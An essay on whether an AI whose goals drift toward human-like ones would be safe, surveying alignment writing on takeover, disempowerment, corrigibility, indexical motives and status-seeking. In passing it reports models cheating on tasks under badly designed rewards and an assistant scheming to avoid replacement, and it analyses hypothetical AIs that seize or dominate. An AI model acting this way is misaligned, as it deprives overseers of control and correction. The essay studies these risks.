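# Would Drift Toward Human-Like Goals Make an AI Safe for Humanity?

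## The hope that human-like goals would make an AI safe

AI alignment is the field of research on how to get artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. A system that competently pursues other goals is misaligned, and much of the field's writing is about what would happen if such a system became far more capable than any person. Writers in the field most fear a takeover, in which an AI gains control that humans can no longer reverse. A takeover might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive with no further say in how the world goes. Both cases count as disempowerment, because humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future.

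The best-known argument for expecting AI to be disastrous for humanity starts from how strange an AI's goals would be. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, set out the argument in a December 2025 talk. He took it from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the argument, current methods will leave an AI with a mix of alien drives that happened to score well in training. Such an AI would most prefer a world that humans would find worthless. If it were superintelligent, meaning well beyond human ability, it could take over and create that world, and humanity would lose everything it cares about.

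Today's leading AI systems, however, are language models, which learn mostly from human writing. Some people find this reassuring. They expect that if such a system turned out misaligned and its goals kept changing, the goals would move toward human ones, and they think humans could live with an AI like that. They could be right about the drift and still be wrong that humans could live with the result.

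### From human text to an AI assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model receives the opening of a document and predicts what comes next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Developers repeat this over a vast body of books, news articles, forum threads and computer code, most of it written by people. The result is a base model, which is very good at predicting text.

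Predicting text about people requires some understanding of people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a short story that a base model helped to write. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, but doesn't know that he has been pursuing the same job for months. In the finished story, he gives her a lukewarm reference and her chances fade. To produce this, the model has to represent what each of them wants and how David would act when those goals conflict. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can simulate "personas". In their account, a base model can simulate a huge number of them, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots.

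Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score may come from human judgements or from a program that checks whether code runs. The trained model can still act like the base model and simply predict text. When Marks and colleagues asked the fully trained Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file.

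Value drift is a change over time in what an agent pursues for its own sake. A man has drifted if he once wanted money to help his family and twenty years later wants it for its own sake, but not if he has only changed how he earns it. In an AI, drift could come from further training or long use. Researchers already see a mild, related effect in long conversations, where a model can move away from its usual assistant character.

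### The case for the hope

The argument for this hope is that language models learn how to behave from human text, and most humans are fairly decent. Humans have long had weapons and grudges but have not exterminated one another. By this reasoning, an AI whose goals drifted toward human goals should be tolerable to live with, even if it was not perfectly aligned.

Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher and former AI engineer, wrote a fuller version of this argument at someone's request, warning that his own beliefs are rather more nuanced. In this version, humans are "semi-aligned". Some are criminals, but they have not killed off the human race, and societies in which a small group has taken all power from everyone else, such as North Korea, are rare. People are typically decent, particularly when law and society give them suitable incentives. They also don't pursue a single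 goal as far as possible at the expense of everything else, as a strict maximiser would.

The statement then applies this to machines. A language model's behaviour is a distillation of human psychology that reinforcement learning has adjusted somewhat, so its personas should also be semi-aligned by default. The developer's job is to make the default persona better than most humans. Most failures should then be partial and familiar. Dearnaley thinks sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, looks like ordinary people-pleasing. He accepts that a model could be a subtle, patient deceiver, which he likens to high-functioning psychopathy, but he thinks this is a small part of the problem. Such deception is a human pattern present in the training text, and he expects researchers to be able to recognise its traces inside the model.

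Elsewhere he mentions a finding that supports the claim about human decency. In experiments, most people will go out of their way to punish someone who has broken a moral norm, even when the offence did not hurt them, their family or their friends. Researchers have so far not reproduced this in other primates. A model that learns from humans could learn a concern for justice that goes beyond personal advantage.

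Cosmos Institute's essay *Alignment By Default?* offers a more philosophical defence. It responds to an older argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. The essay accepts that this is logically possible but denies that it is a good guide to language models. The essay argues that human writing is full of evaluation: someone who makes a promise is bound by it, someone who is accused is expected to answer, and someone who offers an excuse admits that there was a standard to meet. A system that predicts such text well has to learn these relations, and its most likely outputs will reflect them. Post-training then selects from behaviour that already has a moral structure, so the essay concludes that we should expect partial alignment by default.

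The obvious objection is that a model can represent human norms without obeying them, just as an actor can play a saint without being one. Cosmos Institute raises this objection itself, and answers that a simulator that has learned the whole range of human moral life at least gives post-training something to work with. It also describes evidence that would count against its view, such as a system trained without any human language, demonstrations or feedback that developers could align as readily as a language model. The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests, since its author accepts that models inherit "all of us", including the corner-cutting and concealment.

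The boldest claim on this side is that an advanced AI trained purely to do what a human would do would probably pose no existential threat. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025) make this argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept human extinction. An AI that seized total control and then let everyone die would be easy to tell from a human on both counts, whereas an advanced imitator should be hard to tell from one. This kind of training pushes the system only toward being indistinguishable from people, and Cohen and Hutter regard that target as fundamentally safe.

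Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper answering six arguments to the contrary. One, which they draw from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that "do this task optimally" is a simpler idea than "do this task as a human would", so a learner might settle on it instead. The optimal way to do almost anything might begin with taking control of the world. They reply that no human has ever planned like that. Even very thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, is very different from conquering the planet to make sure the paper gets finished, and a system capable of taking over the world should be able to notice the difference.

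The idea also has earlier formal work behind it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al., 2022) studies an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask a human demonstrator what to do, though its requests quickly become rarer. For any event that would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, the paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on how likely the event becomes when the imitator acts instead. This guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so if a certain human would probably do something terrible in a certain position, the theorem gives no assurance that a copy of that human would refrain.

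The 2025 argument has two important limits. It covers only an AI that takes total control and then causes or allows extinction, not one that takes control and keeps humans alive under its rule. It also excludes the systems that worry Cohen and Hutter most, which are reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners. They say the risk from these systems differs starkly from the risk from imitators, because developers train them to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible.

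Current language models combine imitation with reinforcement learning. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all the leading ones as agents that pursue reward but are penalised in training for straying far from the base model's predictions. They argue that this penalty does not reliably constrain an advanced agent when the base model only predicts what a trustworthy person would do. Even if pure imitation is safe, that safety may therefore not carry over to the products that companies sell.

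### Whether goals would drift toward human ones

One can assume for the sake of argument that an AI would drift toward human-like goals, since the harder question is whether people would be safe afterwards. But whether the drift would happen is an open question, with arguments on both sides.

A model might drift toward human-like goals because post-training seems to change its pretrained behaviour only shallowly. Dearnaley cites work by Ji, Wang and others on the PKU-Alignment team. *Language Models Resist Alignment* describes an elastic effect in which models tend to rebound after fine-tuning (a short round of additional training). Cosmos Institute relies on a 2024 study with the same result, and explains that models slip back toward their pretraining behaviour when later training removes or contradicts what they learned in post-training. Models learn their pretraining behaviour from human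 text, so a model that loses the effects of post-training should end up somewhat human-like. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't demonstrate the relevant kind of drift. The rebound appears when somebody retrains the model, whereas the hope concerns a capable agent whose goals shift over time, perhaps without anyone directing the change.

On the other side, reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks may add new drives. It can certainly create goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random numbers have learned superhuman chess and Go without copying any human games, so their goal-directed behaviour did not come from human writing. They also describe how something similar might happen in a language model. If a developer rewards an assistant for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to try different personas until one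 holds the user's attention. None of the personas would need to have the goal of engaging users, yet the system as a whole would behave as if it had that goal.

It is uncertain how much this happens in practice. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the international scientific report of that name, gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, which gives new drives more room to form. Carlsmith showed his audience the private reasoning of an OpenAI model deciding whether to cheat on a task, which kept lapsing into phrases such as "they parted illusions". He thought it reasonable to see a hint of an alien mind in this, but was unsure what it meant. Dearnaley thinks reinforcement learning carries too little information to build whole new behaviours and mostly strengthens or weakens existing human ones. Even models that had learned to cheat under badly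 designed rewards struck him as human, rather like an addict who is trustworthy until alcohol is involved. Marks and colleagues think scaling up post-training could make models less human-like, though they did not see this happen during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

### The argument against the hope

Suppose then that the drift does occur, and that a very capable AI ends up with human-like goals, meaning goals within the range of motives found among actual people, good and bad. The case for alarm in Yudkowsky and Soares's book no longer applies as it stands, because the drives are no longer alien. A different argument takes its place:

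1. The human range includes status-seeking, the wish to dominate, loyalty to one's own group and indifference to outsiders.
2. Part of what restrains these motives among humans is rough equality of power, mutual dependence, and institutions such as courts and elections.
3. A superhuman AI would lack those restraints.
4. Humans could be outsiders or subordinates in the eyes of such an AI.
5. Therefore the human-likeness of an AI's goals does not by itself make the AI safe for humanity.

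Knowing only that an AI's goals are human-like is therefore not enough to conclude that the AI is safe. This is a weaker claim than saying that a human-like AI would probably seize power, or that a randomly chosen person would become a tyrant if given the chance. Carlsmith has a similar reaction to the idea of one human as an arbitrarily powerful dictator of the universe ("Not great"), and he qualifies his remark that humans are not omnicidal with the word "yet".

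Premise 1 requires only that these motives fall within the range, not that they predominate. Defenders of the hope mostly concede it. Marks and colleagues, for example, see advantages in human-like AI but expect its dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment.

The argument depends more on premise 2. The hope relies on the peaceful record of people who could not have overpowered everyone else even if they had wanted to. Dearnaley's semi-aligned humans behave best when law enforcement is nearby. Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever controlled all of humanity, which is as consistent with people being unwilling to do so as with their being unable. The words "part of" allow for conscience and affection, which an AI might inherit along with other human traits. The more of human decency conscience explains, the less the missing restraints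 support the argument.

Premise 3 depends on how power is distributed once AI systems surpass human ability. A single AI far ahead of everything else would have no equals and might soon no longer need people. Many AIs of similar strength would still have to take one another into account and might build their own institutions, but institutions that keep AIs from harming each other would not necessarily protect humans.

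As for premise 4, an AI that learned to be a person from human text might see itself as one of us. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They also warn that a human-like character that believed people had forced it into menial work without its consent might come to resent its developer, or humanity as a whole, as a human in that position might.

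## The difference between human-like and human-compatible goals

A goal is human-like if it is of a kind that actual people have, good or bad. It is human-compatible if a very powerful agent could pursue it and still leave humans alive, free and able to shape their future. A goal can meet either definition and fail the other, but people who hope that a human-like AI would be safe tend to confuse the two.

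The words "very powerful" are essential, because almost any goal is harmless in an agent too weak to act on it. A shoe shop worker who longs to rule the world, for example, doesn't make anyone less free.

### What "human-like" can mean

An AI might resemble people in its concepts, its drives or its behaviour, and writers use the same word for all of these.

An AI with human-like concepts sorts the world roughly as people do, so "promise" and "paperclip" mean about the same to it as they do to us. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) mostly uses "human-like" in this sense. He points out in a footnote that a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible would have human-like motivations if it had the ordinary concept of a paperclip, even though no real person has that goal.

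A drive is something the agent pursues for its own sake, such as affection, rank, revenge or being left in peace. The definition of human-like goals above concerns drives, so the paperclip machine's goals are not at all human-like.

An AI's behaviour is human-like if it does what a person would do, including in situations it has never met. Carlsmith thinks this overall pattern matters more than the mechanisms that produce it, since human behaviour also comes from a tangle of heuristics and circuits. The imitator that Cohen and Hutter defend is human-like in this sense. But human-like behaviour doesn't guarantee human-like drives, or the reverse. A system with very strange drives might act like a polite office worker in every situation anyone has tried. An ordinary human drive can also produce new behaviour when the agent has new options. For example, a jealous husband who could read every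 message on Earth would do things no jealous husband has done before.

Human-like goals also depend on which human the AI is like. It could resemble the typical human, who is fairly decent and fairly self-interested, a particular person, who might be a nurse, a swindler or an emperor, or humans as they would like to be. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's old proposal for what an AI should aim at, belongs to the last group. Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, describes it as an AI's prediction of what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had characters closer to their own ideals. He finds this somewhat hand-wavy, because nobody knows whether the extrapolation would settle on a single answer.

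The hope draws on all of these at different points. Learning from human text makes it plausible that an AI would end up like some actual human. The evidence that people are decent is about typical humans living among equals. To feel comfortable handing over the planet, one would want an AI much closer to humans as they would like to be. The definition of human-like goals includes the goals of every actual human, because training on human text doesn't by itself limit the result to the goals of kind people.

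### What "human-compatible" requires

An AI's goals can be compatible with humanity to different degrees. The lowest degree requires only that humanity survive, even as a small population on a reserve.

The next grade is freedom from disempowerment. People can lose power in several ways, and the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sorts them out by starting from two ordinary meanings of the word. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't do. Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a wide range of actions. From these he arrives at three kinds of loss:

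- Domination is living under someone's illegitimate power. A good basketball coach has power over the team, choosing who plays where and how they train, but the players consent and benefit, so the coach does not dominate them.
- Incapacitation is losing the power to build a good life from day to day, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaningful things to do.
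- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. Individuals might still live pleasantly, but AI systems would make the decisions that shape society.

The highest grade is flourishing, where people live good lives and aren't merely free to try. Human-compatible goals have to reach the grade of freedom, but they needn't guarantee flourishing. Free people sometimes make themselves miserable, and an AI that prevented this by making their choices for them would take away their freedom.

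Some philosophers hold that the ability to control people at will is domination, even if no one uses it. Bales thinks very capable AI systems with control of armies and economies would plausibly dominate humans in that sense. He focuses on domination that someone actively exercises, and the definition of human-compatible goals has to do the same. Otherwise the AI's strength alone would determine whether its goals counted as human-compatible.

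Bales shows that AI systems gaining power doesn't necessarily mean that humans lose it. Gaining power over people takes power from them, but gaining power to do things need not take power from anyone. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients who recover can do more as well. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. This argument is about power to do things, so by itself it doesn't show that anyone would lose power.

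Human disempowerment doesn't follow from this without further claims. An AI might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them switching it off. Bales observes that this motive applies only if the AI is strong enough to control humans but still weak enough to need or fear them. Even then, trade might take fewer resources than force, as it often does for countries. If humans were neither useful nor threatening, an AI whose goals span vast distances and long periods could still disempower them by using up the land, energy and materials they live on.

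The breadth of a goal is therefore very important, and humans can have broad goals too. Many people want little more than a garden and some grandchildren, while others have wanted an empire that would last a thousand years. Both goals are human-like, but they would have very different effects in an agent able to achieve them.

Bales mostly assumes that the AI has no concern for human flourishing, but a human-like AI might well have some. He describes one possible result, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a thriving society there, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Nobody is killed, and daily life might be excellent, but Bales still considers humanity largely disenfranchised. He leaves it somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word, since that depends partly on whether one thinks the outcome is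 bad. By the definition above, the scenario is a borderline case because people can shape their own future on Earth but not the wider future.

He is doubtful about the extreme scenarios. He thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems turn out to be vastly more capable than humans and have very broad goals, but that the existing arguments for expecting this are speculative.

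### Four cases

Since the definitions are independent, there are four possible combinations.

| | Human-compatible | Not human-compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like drives | A conscientious trustee, which looks after people's affairs and gives up control when they ask | An autocrat, which keeps people alive under its rule |
| Drives unlike any human's | An alien but reliable instruction-follower | A paperclip maximiser |

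The trustee might have run a city's water and electricity for thirty years when the residents vote to build a reservoir in a place it considers second-rate. It explains its objections and then builds the reservoir where they want it. Some years later they vote to replace the trustee with a different system, and it hands over the passwords. Good executors and civil servants behave like this, out of loyalty, professional pride or affection for the people they serve. Affection alone would not be enough, because a guardian that loved the residents just as much but refused to hand over the passwords would be in the same category as the autocrat.

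The autocrat wants admiration, security and loyal followers, as people do. It feeds its subjects because a ruler needs subjects, and its favourites may live very well. It passes the survival grade but fails the next one. If a human dictator ruled the world, humanity as a species would still have its say by Bales's definition, although nearly everyone would have lost theirs. If an AI with exactly the same motives ruled instead, humanity would not have a say even as a species.

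The instruction-follower's inner workings would make no sense to us. It might have some bizarre mixture of drives that happens to make it do what people tell it, including stopping when they tell it to. People remain in charge because they give the instructions. But its compatibility depends on who gives them, since, as Bales notes, a group of humans could use AI systems to disempower everybody else.

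The paperclip maximiser has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It isn't hostile to humans, but it could use the land they farm and the atoms in their bodies, so it fails even the survival grade. Bales takes the point about atoms from Yudkowsky and adds that nobody has shown that AI systems would have goals this broad.

The table doesn't show how likely each combination is. Most people will find the trustee, the autocrat and the paperclip maximiser easy to imagine. The instruction-follower is harder to accept, because strange drives sound dangerous in themselves.

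### How alien motives could be safe

Carlsmith argues that an AI's goals needn't be human-like for it to be safe. He accepts that the drives of today's kind of AI may well be strange. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI pushing very hard toward slightly wrong long-term values would produce a world worth almost nothing to humans, a claim called value fragility. But he rejects the idea that a safe AI needs the right long-term values.

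Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's distinction between "sovereign" and "corrigible" AIs. A sovereign AI wants exactly what humans would want on reflection, so people could let it shape the entire future without keeping any power to correct it. A corrigible AI doesn't want exactly what humans want, but it still doesn't kill them or take over. People also use "corrigible" more narrowly for an AI that accepts being switched off or having its values changed. Carlsmith notes that these two uses differ, because humans resist death and brainwashing but are not, at least at present, trying to kill everyone.

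A sovereign AI takes control. Even one with perfect long-term values would have much the same reason to do so as any other AI, since control would help it bring about the future it wants. That future might be wonderful, but humans would no longer be deciding it, so the AI could meet the standard of flourishing and still fail on disempowerment. Carlsmith wants AI systems that don't take control at all, and he thinks developers should aim for safe instruction-following.

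He expects this target to allow for more error. A safe instruction-follower rejects actions that break its instructions or involve seizing power, and it treats these as features of the action itself. Similarly, a person with a rule against lying won't lie today even if they foresee that telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies later, whereas someone trying to minimise the total number of lies would tell the one lie now.

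Carlsmith compares rejecting options for a takeover to sorting photographs. Suppose a program's concept of a cat is slightly off. It will probably still do well at picking the cats out of a pile of new photos. But if you ask it to create the most cat-like image possible, it will search for whatever best fits that concept, and the result may not look like a cat to anyone else. Steering the whole future toward the best possible outcome is more like creating that image.

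He makes the same point with an invented value called "schmonesty", which leads to the same behaviour as honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If caring about honesty is enough to keep one AI safe, an AI that cares about schmonesty instead might be safe too, because the unusual cases may never come up, or may not be the dangerous ones. Even two honest people rarely have exactly the same idea of honesty. An AI that pushed schmonesty to an extreme might act very oddly, but being as schmonest as possible right now doesn't generally require gaining power, whereas more power would help with nearly all long-term goals.

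The best-known objection is that a strong optimiser finds ways around its constraints. Suppose somebody tells an AI with a firm aversion to lying to make as much money as it can over ten years. It may find an equally harmful plan that involves no lies, perhaps by saying only things that are technically true. If it has thousands of ways to take over, ruling out those that involve lying leaves all the others. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Carlsmith agrees that it is real, but points out that it applies equally to an AI with perfectly human scruples. If the objection holds, an AI that met the highest human standards of virtue would find a virtuous way to take over. The objection therefore gives no particular reason to prefer human-like scruples to alien ones.

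It is also hard to decide how much weight the constraint should have. With too little, the AI lies whenever the stakes are high. With infinite weight, it may focus so much on the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie that it stops being useful. Carlsmith favours a finite weight, which developers would then have to get roughly right.

One reader who replied to his essay thought he was underestimating the problem. People often follow rules because they want to see themselves as honest and want others to approve of them, so the rules are part of what they care about most. Current training rewards an AI mainly for getting results, and the reader expected this to produce a planner that aims at results, with the rules as a thin shell around it. If that is right, becoming more human-like would help, but only if the AI came to care about rules the way people do.

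Carlsmith's case is strongest for AI systems of intermediate ability, where developers can also limit the AI's opportunities to go rogue. It also relies on how well the models of late 2025 kept behaving well in new situations, so failures by later models would weaken it. He admits that strange drives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and he would much rather not rely on a superintelligence with drives nobody understands. He has made it plausible that the instruction-follower could exist, but he doesn't claim that anybody knows how to build one at every level of ability.

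### Copying a motive does not copy its beneficiary

How familiar a motive is doesn't determine whether it is safe. One simple reason a familiar motive can be unsafe has to do with the word "my".

Anna puts her own family first. If developers could copy this motive perfectly into an AI, the AI would put its own family first, perhaps its copies or successors, rather than Anna's. Philosophers call words like "I", "my" and "here" indexical, because what they refer to depends on who is using them. A motive can be indexical too. Anna's could be written as F(x), "x's family comes first", where x is whoever has the motive. It becomes F(Anna) in Anna and F(AI) in the AI, so the same motive benefits different families.

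Two parents who each want the last place at a school for their own child are in conflict because they have the same kind of goal. An AI that perfectly copied human selfishness would likewise compete with every selfish human, and if it were much stronger than they are, it would usually win.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses coffee to illustrate an early version of this point. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what people want by watching them act. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee. The robot should then want them to have what they want, rather than want coffee for itself.

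Their solution is to treat the situation as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human's preferences set the reward, and the robot doesn't know them at first. In one example the reward is θp + (1 − θ)q, where p is the number of paperclips made, q is the number of staples, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the human prefers paperclips. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.8, 90 paperclips are worth 72, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 staples are worth 18. If the robot sees the human make two paperclips and concludes that θ is high, it makes 90 paperclips. It then looks like a small paperclip maximiser, but it would have made staples for a human who preferred them.

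Many human motives don't refer to the person who holds them, so an AI could copy them without this problem. Hatred of cruelty and the belief that nobody should go hungry, for example, favor the same beneficiaries whoever holds them. The argument applies only to self-preservation, ambition, family feeling and loyalty to one's own side, though these are a large part of what motivates most people.

Motives that name humans directly avoid the switch of beneficiary, but they can go wrong in other ways. An AI could act on "keep humans happy" by running people's lives for them. "Keep humans in charge of their future" is better. Carlsmith thinks a long-term motive to keep humans empowered might restrain some harmful power-seeking, but he considers it risky to rely on. He also worries about AI systems that defer to people only because they are unsure what people want. Such a system has a reason to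 settle the question, for example by scanning someone's brain without asking, and it may stop deferring once it is sure of the answer.

### The evolutionary version of the argument

In *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, Dearnaley (2025) gives a reason to expect that many human motives will contain a hidden "my". Natural selection favours creatures that protect themselves and their relatives. A species whose members cared only about the welfare of some unrelated species would not last. Dearnaley says that no human is really aligned with any other human, because everyone has a self-interested agenda. People do cooperate, helped by an evolved sense of fairness, but he sees this as a compromise among creatures that each have their own interests.

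A tool has no such interests. Evolution also shapes a beaver's dam, but for the beaver's benefit, not the dam's. Dearnaley thinks an AI should be like the dam. Because people build an AI, they can in principle give it goals that are entirely about human welfare, which evolution could never do with a living thing. He had already argued in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024) that evolved and constructed agents tend to have predictably different motives.

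Language models blur this distinction because they did not evolve, but they learn from the writing of humans, who did. When a base model simulates a person, that person usually wants to survive and get ahead. Dearnaley says the base model has no survival instinct of its own, and he compares it to a magic stage on which animated puppets play human beings. Because the puppets still act as if they had lives to protect, he calls a base model unaligned and a hard place to start from. He suspects that some of this behaviour shows through when a finished assistant schemes to avoid replacement by a newer model.

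That sounds very different from the "semi-aligned" humans Dearnaley described when, at someone's request, he wrote out the case for the hope. Both descriptions can be true. A semi-aligned person is a decent enough neighbour but still looks after their own interests, so the danger they pose depends on how much power they have. Dearnaley thinks people could probably form a workable alliance with human-like AI systems of about their own ability, as they do with one another. But a far more capable AI could manipulate and outmanoeuvre them. He writes that the best they could then hope for would be to become its domesticated animals.

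A reader commented that copying human values into an AI wouldn't stop it from killing you, and that ambition and the desire to dominate were even more dangerous than self-preservation. Dearnaley agreed with the first point but added that not all human values are part of the problem. Most people believe that humans have a right not to be killed, and feel this especially strongly about themselves. An aligned AI would keep the general belief without the special concern for itself.

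Dearnaley's argument proves less than it may seem to. Evolution explains why humans have their motives, but a motive that evolved because it helped its bearers can still be concern for someone else. Parents love their children, not their genes, and people also love unrelated children they adopt. A model that learned this kind of love from human writing would have learned an unselfish motive, whatever its origin. It is also unclear what self-interest would mean for a language model. Dearnaley says it isn't obvious whether such a system "dies" when the character it is playing changes, when a conversation ends, or when the company retires the model. A survival instinct copied from humans would need a self to protect, and how far the AI's interests conflicted with ours would depend greatly on what it took that self to be.

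The evolutionary argument would apply much more directly if AI systems themselves began to evolve. Dearnaley expects that machines bred in competition with one another would develop survival drives, as animals did. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI, similarly concludes that superintelligent systems could pose a grave danger to human societies if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. In that case, the machines would develop self-interest through their own evolution, whether or not they had been trained on human writing.

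## Status-seeking and the wish to dominate

Unlike a survival instinct, which can concern one agent alone, ambition always involves others, because rank is relative. How an ambitious AI would treat people depends on what it wanted from them. Psychologists who study rank have separate terms for the main possibilities.

Status, or prestige, is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) adds that people give status to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their own goals. A surgeon, for example, has status among younger surgeons who want to learn from her. Power comes from controlling resources or being able to punish, so people defer to the powerful because they have to. A boss who got his job through his family, and whose staff don't respect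 him, has power without status.

Dominance means gaining or keeping rank by frightening people. Anderson and colleagues take this definition from the psychologist Joey Cheng and others, who study dominance as a separate path to influence. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) describe rank in human societies as "granted as well as grabbed", meaning it comes from reputation as well as intimidation.

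Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups stand above others. Psychologists measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements about group equality and hierarchy. It differs from personal ambition, since a servant can believe firmly in aristocracy. An AI with this preference might not care about its own position but might still think that AIs should stand above humans, or humans above AIs.

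### How strong these motives are in people

Researchers disagree about whether the wish for status is a basic human motive. Several well-known lists of basic motives leave it out, and some theorists think people want status only because they want others to accept them. Anderson and colleagues set four criteria for a basic motive: satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, it drives many kinds of behaviour, people want its object for its own sake, and it appears across cultures, ages and personalities. After reviewing studies from psychology, economics, public health and other fields, they concluded that the wish for status meets all four.

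Some of their evidence comes from friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, where researchers measured status through ratings by other members, people's own reports and who became a leader. People with higher status were happier. The average standardised coefficient was 0.45, so roughly, someone one standard deviation above average in status was a little under half a standard deviation above average in well-being. That alone doesn't show which causes which. But when MBA students left business school for jobs, their well-being rose if their status had risen and fell if it had fallen. In an experiment, researchers asked people to imagine meeting someone whom others respected either a great deal or very little. Those who felt higher in status as a result reported greater well-being, though they felt no more accepted than the others.

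The largest study they discuss, by Louis Tay and Ed Diener, covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. Feeling respected went with greater well-being in every region, and it predicted people's positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need in the study. But Tay and Diener measured respect by whether people said they were treated with respect and felt proud of something. A person can say yes to both without outranking anyone, so the study is better evidence that people want respect than that they want to be on top.

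People also differ in how high a rank they want. In one laboratory study, 88 per cent of participants wanted the first or second rank in their group. When researchers asked about people's actual workplaces, sports teams and voluntary groups, only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top. Later studies suggested that people choose a lower rank when they think the group expects it of them, so they may still want a higher rank but not expect to get it.

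The evidence that people have a basic need to dominate is much weaker. Anderson and colleagues excluded studies of dominance from their review and say that few if any scholars believe in a fundamental need to gain influence through fear. In *Social status part 2/2*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human social instincts, proposes a similar innate drive, which he loosely calls "a drive to feel feared". He says that such drives are much stronger in some people than in others. He has not worked out how this one operates in the brain, so it remains a conjecture.

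If the wish to frighten people is rare, an AI that resembled the typical person would probably have little of it. But an AI with human-like goals could resemble an atypical person.

### Why abundance does not satisfy the wish for rank

Advanced AI might produce enough wealth that nobody has to fight over food or houses, as many people hope, but no amount of wealth can give everyone high rank. In a group of *n* members with no ties, the ranks from 1 to *n* always add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, whatever the members own. For five people the total is 15, so if one of them moves up from third to second, somebody else has to move down.

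Economists call a good positional if its value depends on having more of it than other people. In experiments, people often choose a smaller salary that is higher than everyone else's over a larger one that is lower. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway found this preference strongest for attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and weakest for holiday time, which is pleasant even if others get it too. Anderson and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,500 office workers in which seven out of ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title, such as "data storage specialist" instead of "file clerk".

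*Striving for superiority* reports a more direct test, a laboratory experiment with 226 participants. They felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. If people wanted only respect, the participants should have felt just as good in a group where everyone respected each other.

Human societies soften this conflict by offering many ways to gain status. Someone with a lowly job may be the best singer in the choir and the person whose advice the whole family wants. Status depends on what a group values, so a society with many groups has many top places. A superhuman AI could weaken this arrangement because it might be the best at nearly everything any group valued. It might also care about kinds of status for which humans had never competed.

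Losing rank can be dangerous for others as well. In the research that Anderson and colleagues review, people often respond to disrespect with anger and sometimes with violence, especially when the insult is public. When two people are similarly strong, the insulted one has to consider that the other might hit back. An AI that reacted to disrespect as people do, but without fear of retaliation, would be dangerous to mock.

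### Three AIs that care about rank

An AI seeking rank would not necessarily have to kill anybody. An AI that wanted people to fear it would be a harsher version of the autocrat described earlier, which keeps its subjects alive but not free. It would probably keep them weak, watch them closely and punish a few now and then, and it wouldn't need all of them to survive. Frightening them once might not be enough, because people may stop reacting to a threat they have grown used to.

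An AI might instead want free people to admire it. This is the most hopeful version of status-seeking, because status by definition involves voluntary deference. An AI that really cared about voluntary deference would get nothing from forced applause, just as a chess player who wants to be good gets nothing from an opponent who loses on purpose. It would have a reason to keep people alive, independent and able to judge its work, and it might cure diseases and design beautiful cities to earn their praise.

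Even then, things could go wrong in several ways. People give status to those who seem useful, whether or not they are, so the AI could gain more by managing its reputation than by helping. It would benefit from people needing its help, so it might discourage them from learning to do things themselves. It would also have a reason to hold back talented humans and rival AIs, who could take away some of its audience. The audience might also lose interest, and the AI is human-compatible only if it would accept that. It would have to care more about people being free to stop admiring it than about being admired, and a desire for status alone doesn't include that priority.

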